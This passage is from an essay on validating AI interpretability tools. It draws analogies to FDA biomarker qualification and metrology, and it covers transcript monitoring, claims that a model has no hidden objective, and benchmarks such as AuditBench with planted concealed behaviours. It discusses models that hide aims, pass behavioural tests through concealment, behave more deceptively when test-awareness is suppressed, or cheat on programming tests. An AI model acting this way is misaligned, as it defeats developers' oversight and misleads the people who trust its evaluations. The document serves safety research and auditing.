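> A safety team uses a fixed set of latents, with fixed cut-offs, to choose which of a named model's transcripts human reviewers will read. The reviewers decide what to do about each transcript. The team's existing checks on the model's outputs continue.

Suppose the model produces 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain something the team would want to know about. The latents flag 80 of those 100 and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. Reviewers then receive 1,079 transcripts, about 7% of which matter. At five minutes each, reading them takes about 90 hours. The same number of transcripts picked at random would contain about one that matters, so the tool is useful even though most of its flags are wrong.

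False positives take up reviewers' time, and after many of them reviewers may start to skim. False negatives are more serious, because the 20 transcripts that the latents miss will go unread unless another check catches them. A lower cut-off might catch 90 instead of 80, but if it also flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts, the reading would take over 420 hours. Whether ten more cases justify 330 extra hours depends on what is in them, so the team has to consider the consequences when choosing the cut-off.

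For this use, the team needs to know both error rates on transcripts like those it will monitor. The rate of misses is difficult to measure. Reading 1,000 unflagged transcripts at random would most likely turn up none of the 20 missed cases, so the team would need a separate set of known cases. It should also test the reviewers. If they recognise nine in ten of the 80 flagged cases, the system as a whole finds 72 of the 100.

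FDA's warning about multiplicity applies especially to dictionaries. When researchers compare many candidate biomarkers with an outcome, some will match it by chance. In a dictionary with a million latents, a test that accepts 5% of irrelevant ones would wrongly accept about 50,000. The team should therefore choose its latents and cut-offs on one set of transcripts and measure the error rates on another. If the company retrains the model, the team has to measure the error rates again.

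### Supporting a claim that a model has no hidden objective

> A company uses dictionaries and attribution graphs, together with behavioural tests, to support the claim that a named model version is not pursuing an aim it hides from its developers. When a search finds nothing, the company gives that result only as much weight as the method's measured detection rate justifies.

A false positive would lead the company to delay releasing a sound model or retrain it to remove an aim it never had. After a false negative, the company could release a model that works against its users, believing it had checked for this. Because that consequence is so serious, this use requires much stronger evidence than the other two.

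How much a search that finds nothing should reassure a company depends on the method's detection rate. Suppose the company puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10% before the search, and the method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nine in ten hidden objectives, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If it finds half, the chance falls to about 5%, and if it finds one in ten, the chance is still about 9%. Without a measured detection rate, nobody can tell how far the chance has fallen.

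Measuring that rate would require many models with a known hidden objective, and others without one, examined by people who do not know which is which. If a team found the objective in all of 20 test models, the method could still miss as many as 14% of such objectives, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it misses fewer than 5%, the team would need to find the objective in 59 out of 59 models. Even then, the result would apply only to objectives similar to those in the test models.

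Adding behavioural tests reduces the influence of the interpretability tool, as the batch measurements did for the vials. But the batch measurements check the fill volume directly, and no comparable check exists for a hidden objective. A model may pass the behavioural tests because it conceals its aims, so the company would have to argue that the tool and the behavioural tests are unlikely to fail together.

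### A statement for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic already uses these tools when it assesses new models before release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, it reports experimenting with attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". This phrase describes how Anthropic regards the tools more than a context of use. The uses in the card include comparing models' internals and examining emotion-related features during reasoning difficulties. Under FDA's rule, each of these uses would need its own statement.

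For Claude Mythos Preview, whose card Anthropic published in April 2026, the set-up is clearer. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through a snapshot of the model. Labels on its latents included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To find the latents that mattered, the researchers used gradient attribution, which estimates from local slopes how much a small change in each latent would change the output. The aim was to understand why the model behaved as it did. A statement for that use could have read:

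> Anthropic's researchers use one sparse autoencoder, trained on one layer of a named snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, to suggest which internal concepts contributed to a harmful action they have already found. They describe a latent as a cause only if changing it in the model changes the action more than equal changes to randomly chosen latents do. They draw no conclusion from a latent's absence.

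The main false positive is a label that suggests a motive the model may not have had. A latent that responds to descriptions of guilt may be active because the transcript concerns wrongdoing, but readers could take its label to mean that the model felt guilty or knew it was doing wrong. If the "avoiding suspicion" latent is active in 8 of 10 harmful transcripts but also in 7 of 10 harmless transcripts about computer security, its activity is weak evidence of a motive. Anthropic would therefore need to compare harmful transcripts with harmless ones on the same subjects, and to check that people who see the latents explain the behaviour better than people who only read the transcript.

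The main false negative is a motive that the dictionary does not represent or that forms in another layer. This error does limited damage because the statement rules out concluding that a motive is absent when the tool does not find it. If the released model differs from the snapshot, Anthropic would also have to show that the dictionary works as well on the released model.

A statement of intended use also requires researchers to decide in advance what they will do about a result. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, suppressing its internal representations of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than in earlier models. According to the technology site AllThings.How, Anthropic noted that the finding needed more work and had not fully resolved it before release. Releasing the model may have been reasonable, but outsiders could judge that decision more easily if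 Anthropic had published beforehand how large an increase would delay a release. This threshold corresponds to FDA's concept of the smallest change that would alter a decision.

Claims of absence also appear in these cards. Anthropic writes in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". This is weaker than saying the model has no hidden objective, since it only compares Opus 5 with what Anthropic already knew. It still depends on how often the company's methods would have detected a new problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, praises that earlier card for admitting its limits but finds some of its verdicts more confident than the methods warrant. One reason is that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may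 reflect shared assumptions.

### Why few biomarkers have qualified

FDA's framework may be sound in principle, but its record is a reason for caution about copying it. *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), a white paper from the US advocacy organisation Friends of Cancer Research, reports that 61 biomarker programmes had entered the process by July 2025. Only 8 had been qualified, and about half had not got past the first stage, a letter of intent. *Biomarker Qualification* (Brennan, 2018) reported the same total of 8 when FDA issued its draft, although the two counts may not cover the same programmes.

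FDA's reviews of letters of intent commonly overrun their target by about three months, and reviews of the next document, the qualification plan, by about seven. But applicants account for most of the time. They take a median of 32 months to submit a plan after FDA accepts their letter, and 47 months if the biomarker is to serve as a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for the outcome that matters to patients. Friends of Cancer Research also blames weak incentives. One company or group pays for the evidence, which then becomes available to everyone, and a company can often get a biomarker accepted for a single drug without qualifying it at all. Companies are also unsure whether FDA's reviewers will accept a qualified biomarker without asking for more evidence.

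These delays would be worse for interpretability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 less than six months after Claude Opus 4.6, so a company that needed 32 months to plan a study of one model's dictionary would finish long after it had replaced the model. A workable scheme would have to qualify a procedure for building and checking dictionaries, with a short list of tests to repeat on each new model. The white paper similarly recommends that biomarker applicants declare expected changes in advance, along with the evidence each change would require.

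Its larger proposal is to replace the single decision with four tiers. Tool validation would establish only that an assay measures reliably. Exploratory recognition would mean that a biomarker is scientifically credible and worth studying further. Development qualification would permit defined uses in trials, and full qualification would let companies rely on the biomarker across programmes. Applicants could enter at whichever tier matched the maturity of their evidence, and within each tier FDA would demand more for riskier uses. Congress would have to change the law, which currently treats qualification as one decision on a complete package.

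The working group behind the proposal included employees of Amgen, Biogen, Genentech and other companies that would benefit from earlier recognition. A partial status can also make people overconfident if they hear "recognised by FDA" and forget the tier. Still, tiers would suit interpretability well. A tool used to propose hypotheses would need little more than exploratory recognition, while one used to support a claim about hidden objectives would need the strongest evidence in the scheme.

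Even the lowest tier requires proof that a tool reliably captures "the measurement of interest". For a cholesterol test, that is a concentration in the blood, but for a latent labeled "avoiding suspicion", somebody would first have to specify what quantity inside the model the latent measures.

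## Is there a definite quantity for these tools to measure?

To judge whether a latent's number is right, people need to state its measurand, as a laboratory does for a cholesterol test. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the standard reference for the term, the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM). In its third edition, JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand* defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured".

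An instrument may respond to something other than the intended quantity. JCGM gives the example of measuring a steel rod at 23 °C when the intended quantity is its length at 20 °C. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree, so even a perfect ruler would give a reading about 36 micrometres too long for a one-metre rod. We can correct for this only because the definition of the length specifies a temperature.

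If the definition allowed any room temperature between 18 °C and 23 °C, the rod would have a 60-micrometre range of lengths, all equally correct. JCGM calls this definitional uncertainty, because it comes from a definition that leaves some details open. It is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity, so a better ruler cannot reduce it. Mari, in *Definitional Uncertainty*, attributes it to a possible difference between people's model of a thing and the thing itself. For example, describing a rod by a single length treats its ends as perfectly flat, but they never are, and a fine enough instrument would measure many lengths.

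"How active deception is in the model" is much vaguer than "the length of the rod" because it specifies no layer, token or unit, and no rule for what counts as deception. JCGM also objects when chemists use the name of a substance as a measurand, because a substance is not a quantity. "Cholesterol" has to become "the concentration of cholesterol in this person's serum", and "deception" would also have to be restated as a quantity.

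### Quantities that a procedure defines

Some measurands are defined only relative to a way of measuring them. Creatine kinase, for example, is an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged muscle. Laboratories usually mix serum with chemicals the enzyme acts on and measure the speed of the reaction, not the amount of enzyme. That speed depends on temperature, acidity and the amounts of the chemicals. The same serum might give 100 units at 30 °C and 170 at 37 °C (invented figures), and neither reading would be wrong.

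ISO's definition of enzyme activity makes the measuring procedure part of the measurand (Theodorsson, 2022, *Glossary*). For creatine kinase, the full description of the measurand includes the reaction whose rate the laboratory measures, the reference procedure and the type of sample.

The drawback is that two procedures can give different results under the same enzyme's name. In a 2002 survey of 950 laboratories, bias for one liver enzyme ranged from −60% to +30%. Results for several enzymes became much more comparable after clinical chemists agreed on reference procedures.

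Glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), a measure of average blood sugar, shows that a quantity first defined by a laboratory procedure can later be given a chemical definition. The name originally referred to a peak seen when laboratories separated haemoglobin on a column, which also contained some other molecules. An international working group then defined HbA1c as the fraction of haemoglobin's beta chains that carry a sugar on their first amino acid. NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* describes the reference methods, which cut haemoglobin with an enzyme and measure the end pieces with and without the sugar.

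A common threshold for diagnosing diabetes is 6.5% on the older scale, which is about 4.8% under the new definition. Doctors were already using the older scale to guide treatment when the working group wrote its definition, and American doctors still use it.

### What a latent's number could refer to

No standards body has listed measurands for interpretability, but the VIM's definition can be applied to three candidates.

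Most people would like a latent to measure a true feature, meaning a direction that the model uses to represent some property. This is the hardest candidate to specify. Even if researchers knew the directions, the amounts would not be fixed. In the three-topic example, the text with two units of sport and one of money had the activation (1.5, 0.87). The lists (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1) both rebuild it exactly, because adding one unit of all three topics leaves the activation unchanged. Preferring the first list assumes that the model uses as few topics as possible, which the activation alone cannot confirm. The definition would also need a test for whether a direction belongs to the model, such as whether later layers respond to it.

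A researcher can instead define the quantity by the procedure used to measure it, as with creatine kinase. For example, the quantity could be the activation of latent 4,512 of one published dictionary, at the last token of a text, in layer 8 of a named model. Anyone with the weights can reproduce that number, and a team can find out what it predicts. But the definition covers nothing about the model beyond what the encoder computes, and it doesn't include the latent's label.

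If researchers define the quantity by the training recipe rather than by one finished dictionary, they also have to specify the training text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a "refusal" feature, found in chat-formatted text, that failed to carry over to web text. Clinical chemists settled on one procedure for measuring creatine kinase, but interpretability researchers have no agreed recipe. Two latents labelled "refusal" in different dictionaries may therefore be different measurands.

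The last candidate is the effect of a stated intervention on a stated output. For example, researchers could set one latent's contribution to zero on 200 named prompts and measure how far the probability of a refusal falls. They need no theory of features to do this, and they can measure the effect in the original model. But the definition has to specify what value replaces the latent's contribution. Suppose the probability falls from 80% to 30% when they replace the contribution with zero, but only to 60% when they replace it with its average over ordinary text. If they report only that they "removed" the latent, the effect could be 20 points or 50. This difference is definitional uncertainty, and running more prompts would not reduce it.

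An intervention's effect does not reveal what the latent means. For example, refusals might fall because the model has become worse at understanding requests. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* notes that intervening on one feature often changes several behaviours, and that several features can change the same behaviour. Intervening also disturbs the model, much as a voltmeter that draws current lowers a battery's voltage. JCGM expects people to correct for the voltmeter's effect, but there is no obvious correction for pushing a model into a state that no real text would produce.

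The suitable candidate depends on the intended use. A team that flags transcripts can work with a number defined by the measurement procedure. Researchers who want to explain one harmful action need something closest to the effect of an intervention. Supporting a claim that a model has no hidden objective requires arguing that the dictionary would have contained a latent for the objective if the model had one, which assumes there is a definite set of features for the dictionary to cover.

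### Do dictionaries of different sizes find the same features?

Researchers at Anthropic conjectured in 2023 that a dictionary with enough latents might find the true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested that idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit splits into smaller ones. Most of their evidence comes from eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They also used two dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

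One test of completeness was to add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and check whether the reconstruction improved. If it did, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had the information, which was then counted twice.

Latents whose directions were unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve it. In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match among the 768 latents of the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary's average error was 2.70 where this latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active. The larger dictionary's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

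This could just mean that the smallest dictionary was too small. But larger dictionaries have a different problem, because the sparsity penalty favours merging concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six latents needs two of them to describe a blue square, while one with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one.

If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and have length 1, two latents, each with activity 1, together add 2λ to the loss. A single "blue square" latent needs an activity of √2, which adds only about 1.41λ. Both versions reconstruct the activation exactly, so training favours the merged latent even though the model represents colour and shape separately.

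To find out whether real dictionaries merge concepts, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE rewrote each direction as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's pieces, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

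The pieces explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so part of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein. The case against canonical units is strongest when the two results are combined, because enlarging a dictionary captures things that smaller ones leave out but also merges more things together.

Leask and colleagues tested only two small models and no very large dictionaries, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Dictionary size would then be part of the definition of a procedure-defined measurand.

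### One behaviour, many circuits

Explanations of how a network combines its parts have a similar problem, even in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several equivalent recipes compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They asked whether the usual tests would identify a single recipe and a single place in the network where it runs.

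They first ran the possible subnetworks on their own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each subnetwork as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per subnetwork. That makes about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with one another.

They also tried the opposite approach, in which they started from a recipe and searched for neurons that behave like its steps. A match counted as perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the recipe. They tested only two recipes and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

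As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that the first approach found rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four tasks. The problem may therefore be smaller in language models, which have to fit many tasks into their neurons, but Méloux and colleagues say someone would have to show that it disappears at scale. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

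The large counts from the first approach overstate the problem. A subnetwork qualifies if it gives the right answers with everything else removed, so the count includes subnetworks that can do the task but may contribute little in the full network. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had to pass intervention tests.

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether uniqueness matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, an explanation that predicts a model's behaviour and helps people control it may be good enough, even if other explanations would work equally well. This is reasonable when researchers use circuits to propose hypotheses. It is less reassuring when a company relies on a circuit to predict what a model will do in untested situations, since two explanations that fit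 every test so far may give different predictions for the next one.

### The realist reply, and the history of thermometers

A realist about features can reply that these results concern today's tools, and that the definition of canonical units is too strict. Cholesterol has a definite concentration even though its molecules are made of atoms. Similarly, a model might use an Einstein direction that overlaps with its directions for science and fame.

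There are also signs of real structure. When Leask and colleagues split up a large dictionary, the pieces resembled latents that smaller dictionaries had learned directly from the model's activations. They also mention earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 latents for the days of the week formed a circle. A circle is definite structure, but describing a position on it takes two numbers, so a measurand defined as one direction per feature would not capture it.

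In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) accept that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and instead test whether two models share an interpretation. They hand-wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They generated 100 networks for each program and compared the networks' internal representations. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

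They also compared two families of language model, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task in which a model completes a sentence with the right name. Agreement averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This suggests that how a network computes something can be definite enough to compare, even if nobody can give a unique description of it. But the method requires knowing which components do not matter for the task, and for the language models Sun and Toneva took this from circuits that other researchers had found.

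A realist still has to explain how anyone could tell that a dictionary had found the right features, since researchers have no access to features except through such tools. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes a similar circular problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, people would have had to compare its expansion with the true temperature, which required a thermometer they already trusted.

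In Chang's account, people used a poor standard to build a better one, then used the better one to correct the first, without ever finding a starting point that was beyond doubt. He calls this process epistemic iteration. People first trusted early instruments because they roughly agreed with the sense of touch, and later trusted them over touch, which can be misleading. Lukewarm water, for example, feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold. People then used the freezing and boiling points of water to set a scale. When experimenters found that water boils at different temperatures in different vessels, they used the steam above it instead.

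In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault judged thermometers by whether those of the same type agreed with one another, without trying to settle which substance expands evenly. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred those. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, without relying on any particular substance. Experimenters could then work out small corrections to the air thermometer.

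If Chang is right, researchers can use dictionaries as rough instruments before they have a final definition of a feature, and improve the tool and the concept together. But early thermometer-makers could check their instruments against touch and melting ice, which did not depend on any thermometer. Interpretability researchers lack such a check. The closest equivalent for dictionaries may be artificial models built with known features.

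Thermometers also broadly agreed from early on about which of two things was hotter, whereas dictionaries of different sizes identify different things to measure. Researchers can already apply Regnault's test by training the same kind of dictionary several times and comparing the results.

Chang's example is also a success story, but iteration can end with people giving up a concept. Many physicists of the period thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Later physicists rejected that idea but kept using thermometers. Researchers could likewise give up the concept of features, even if dictionaries remain useful.

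### What kind of assay is a dictionary?

The choice of measurand affects which of Lee and colleagues' four assay classes a dictionary belongs to, and so which errors a user can hope to measure. A dictionary cannot be a definitive quantitative assay, because nobody has a pure sample of a feature from a real language model.

A dictionary might qualify as a relative quantitative assay if researchers had a standard similar to the feature. They could add known amounts of a direction to a model's activation and check whether the latent's reading rises in proportion, as a laboratory does with standard addition. If they added 0, 1, 2 and 3 units of money to the activation for a text with two units of sport, the money latent in the three-topic dictionary would read 0, 0, 1 and 2, revealing the interference from sport. This test measures how the latent responds to the added direction, but the model's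 own representation of money might be different.

Without such a test, a latent's activation remains a quasi-quantitative reading. The assay becomes qualitative when someone uses a cut-off and a label to conclude that a transcript involves deception.

Metrologists disagree about whether a qualitative result is a measurement. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement* excludes nominal properties, those without a size, such as blood group. ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft of the fourth edition, keeps the exclusion but adds a chapter on these properties. It calls the process of identifying them "examination" and uses "examinand" in place of "measurand".

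In comments published by the international metrology bureau BIPM, one objector argued that the new terms would cause confusion because chemists identify substances by interpreting quantitative measurements. The drafters replied that the separate chapter was a strategic decision. A latent with a cut-off fits the objector's description well because its yes-or-no result depends on a continuous value.

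Whichever word people use, they still have to define what they are looking for. If two careful reviewers use the same written definition of deception and disagree about 10 of 100 transcripts, nobody can say whether the latent classified those 10 correctly, and a better dictionary of latents would not settle it.

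## What can a tool be checked against when the right answer is unknown?

Even after defining a quantity, a laboratory still needs a sample whose true value somebody has already established by other means to check whether its instrument measures that quantity correctly.

### Where a laboratory gets its right answers

Laboratories call such a sample a reference material if it is uniform and stable enough that everyone who measures it gets the same answer. For cholesterol, the work starts with very pure crystals. A national measurement institute certifies their purity, and a reference laboratory weighs some out to calibrate a slow but accurate method. The laboratory uses that method to assign a cholesterol value to a pool of human serum, and a manufacturer uses the serum to calibrate the kits that hospitals buy. A hospital's result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of these comparisons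 connects it to the crystals.

Each link adds uncertainty. If three links contribute 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.9%, and careful work at the hospital cannot reduce it.

A reference material must also behave in the instrument as a real sample does, a property called commutability. Manufacturers often freeze-dry serum to preserve it, which can change how it reacts. Suppose two cholesterol methods agree on fresh blood from patients, but one reads 10% lower than the other on a freeze-dried control. A hospital that adjusted the low-reading method to match the control would raise every patient's result by about 11%, even though the original results were fine.

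Interpretability has no equivalent of the crystals, so researchers make test samples with an answer they chose built in, much as a drug laboratory adds a known amount of a drug to drug-free blood. They know the answer exactly, but they still have to show that the samples behave like real models.

### Activations with planted features

The simplest test sample uses no language model. A researcher picks a set of directions, makes millions of artificial activations by adding a few of the directions together each time, and trains a dictionary on those activations. Many papers on SAEs include a small experiment like this, often with fewer than ten features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a much larger shared version with 16,384 planted features.

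Each feature is a random direction in a space of 768 numbers. With 21 times more directions than numbers, the directions have to overlap. On average, a feature and its closest neighbour have a cosine similarity of about 0.15, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. An activation is a sum:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Here each d is a planted direction, each c is the amount of that feature, and b is a fixed offset. About 34 of the c values are above zero at a time.

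To decide which features are active, the program draws a number for each feature from a bell curve and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. A feature that should be active 5% of the time has a threshold of 1.64. The draws are slightly correlated, so some features tend to appear together. Activity rates fall from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. The rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the feature's rank, so feature 400 is active about half as often as feature 100.

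Most of the features also belong to a hierarchy. There are 128 trees with four levels each, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. That makes 85 features per tree and 10,880 in all. The other 5,504 features stand alone. One branch might go from "animal" to "dog" to "golden retriever". A lower feature can be active only when its parent is, and only one of four siblings can be active at once, since an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird.

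Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing dictionaries with 4,096 latents. They deliberately use fewer latents than there are features, because they assume that a real model always has more features than its dictionary has latents.

One of their two recovery scores, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), measures how closely the latents' directions match those of the planted features. It pairs latents with features one to one so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible, and that average is the score. With two pairs, one matching exactly and the other 45 degrees apart, the score is (1 + 0.71)/2, or about 0.85.

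The other score, F1, checks whether a latent is active at the right times. Suppose a feature is present in 100 samples, and its latent is active in 120 samples, including 90 of those 100. The latent's precision is 90/120, or 0.75, and its recall is 90/100, or 0.9. F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 + 0.9), about 0.82. The benchmark reports the average over all latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five designs, with five seeds at each level of sparsity. The Matryoshka design did best, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. Its training also requires the first latents in the list to rebuild the activation on their own. A latent with precision and recall both at 0.88 misses about one in eight occurrences of its feature, and about one in eight of its activations is a false alarm.

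Simple detectors trained on the right answers for one feature at a time reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to do better. This score is more an upper limit than a fair target, because dictionaries are trained without the right answers. But it shows that most of the error comes from the dictionary rather than the data.

Allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision. Two popular designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, performed about equally well. The matching pursuit design, which searches for its latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor recovery scores. When the researchers packed the features more tightly, its reconstruction improved further while its recovery got worse. On a real model, judged by reconstruction alone, it would have looked like the best of the five designs.

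Neither recovery score penalises a dictionary for features it lacks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which uses the benchmark to audit the field's proxy metrics, includes a perfect dictionary hand-built from the first 4,096 planted features. It scores 1.0 on both measures despite having no latent for the other 12,288. That may not matter to a team that wants a few reliable flags, but a company that wants to show something is absent would need a different score, such as the share of all planted features that the dictionary recovers.

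*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a score closer to this one on its own test sample, which had 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space. Each dictionary had exactly 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK dictionary captured about 67% of the variance in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a close match in it. A TopK dictionary matched 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%.

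Matryoshka was one of those three, although it is the best design on SynthSAEBench. By Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's formula, neighbouring features overlap more than twice as much in the smaller space, and the two tests' scores count different things. Still, if two reference materials gave opposite results for an instrument, a laboratory would want to know which was more like a patient's blood, and here we would want to know which test is more like a real model.

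### Networks that run a known program

To test a circuit tracer, researchers need a network whose inner steps they know. Planted activations cannot serve as the test, because no computation produced them. Researchers can build such a network without any training by writing a short program and compiling it into the weights of a transformer that carries it out.

One example program reports what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x by marking each token as x or not, then averaging the marks. The compiler turns the marking into an MLP block and the averaging into attention. For the text "x a x x", the output is 0.75, and a correct attribution graph should show the three x tokens contributing through the marking step.

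A program that counts earlier copies of the current token would be a harder test. The most important step is computing the attention patterns that locate the copies, but attribution graphs freeze those patterns, so the graph would leave that step out. Running a tracer on many compiled programs would show how often this happens.

But compiled networks are unusually tidy because the compiler can give each quantity its own place, whereas a trained model may spread many quantities over the same neurons. They are therefore an easy test, and a tracer that fails on one has a serious problem. *InterpBench*, which Garriga-Alonso co-wrote, offers semi-synthetic transformers as a compromise for testing methods that find circuits. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not consider it directly applicable to SAEs.

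### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can also train a real language model to have a property that it conceals, then see whether an auditor can identify the property. This tests the whole investigation, including the labels and the person or model that interprets them.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models that conceal something they know. One gives hints about a secret word without saying it, another obeys an encoded instruction that it refuses to reveal, and the third acts as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) shows why a dictionary of latents might help uncover such knowledge. In a model whose secret word was "smile", a latent for that word was strongly active on several tokens of a reply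 that never used it.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. SAEs consistently improved its guesses, but a simpler method worked better. The researchers wrote the opening of the audited model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let that model finish the sentence.

Cywiński and colleagues also took a precaution that, in effect, addresses commutability. Training a model on a small, narrow set of examples can leave artificial traces in its activations, which would make tools that read activations look unrealistically good. So they diluted two of their training sets with ten times as much unrelated conversation.

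In a larger exercise, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, by training on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then applying one of two kinds of training not to confess.

The auditor was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58%. That tool had an auxiliary model write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, and did not look inside the audited model. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the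 four types of model.

SAE latents did help in particular cases. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, access to them raised the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, though with each of three other tools it succeeded in 14 or 15. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the latents pointed to the formatting of competitive programming problems, which was a real clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating.

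This second case makes the overall result hard to interpret, because the failure may lie in the dictionary, its labels, the filter that chose which latents to show, or an agent that ignored good evidence. The exercise measures all of these together, which is right for a company that plans to use this exact combination but is less informative about the dictionary alone.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. If a company starts with a 10% estimate that its model has a hidden behaviour, a search that finds nothing would lower that estimate to about 5% at the higher success rate and 8% at the lower one, assuming no false alarms. Nobody knows which type a future model would resemble.

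The exercise also does not measure false alarms, which a laboratory would check before adopting a diagnostic test. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so there were no blanks (models without one), and an agent that named the right behaviour could also have named nine wrong ones in the same run.

### Controls inside a real model

A control can also test the measurement on the model under study. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a case in which a control showed that a measurement was useless at the position where it mattered most.

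The question was whether a model's decision to refuse a request is related to its representation of moral content. One way to test this is to calculate what share of the refusal direction's length lies within the space spanned by three directions that represent moral content. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, and a share of 0.6 lies along the first axis. A low share would suggest that refusal is separate from the model's representation of moral content.

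Reblitz-Richardson made this measurement in the openly available OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the last token before the model's reply, where its decision to refuse can be read. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left each moral direction out of the moral space in turn and measured it against the rest. These directions should have scored high, but they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while 95% of random directions with the same spread as the model's activations scored below 0.557.

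A direction that certainly belonged to the moral space looked no different from a random one. A low score for refusal would therefore have been uninformative, because the method could not have detected a relation that was there. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the position is invalid for this measurement, not that moral content is absent there.

This happens because activations at this position vary in few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many by dividing the square of the summed variances by the sum of their squares. For example, two equal variances give 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. The ratio was 14.7 at this position, compared with more than 40 at the tokens that carry the request. With 14.7 effective dimensions, three directions capture about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, of a random direction's length by chance, which is almost exactly what the positive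 control scored. With 40 dimensions, they would capture only about 0.27.

Reblitz-Richardson proposes four habits for avoiding such mistakes:

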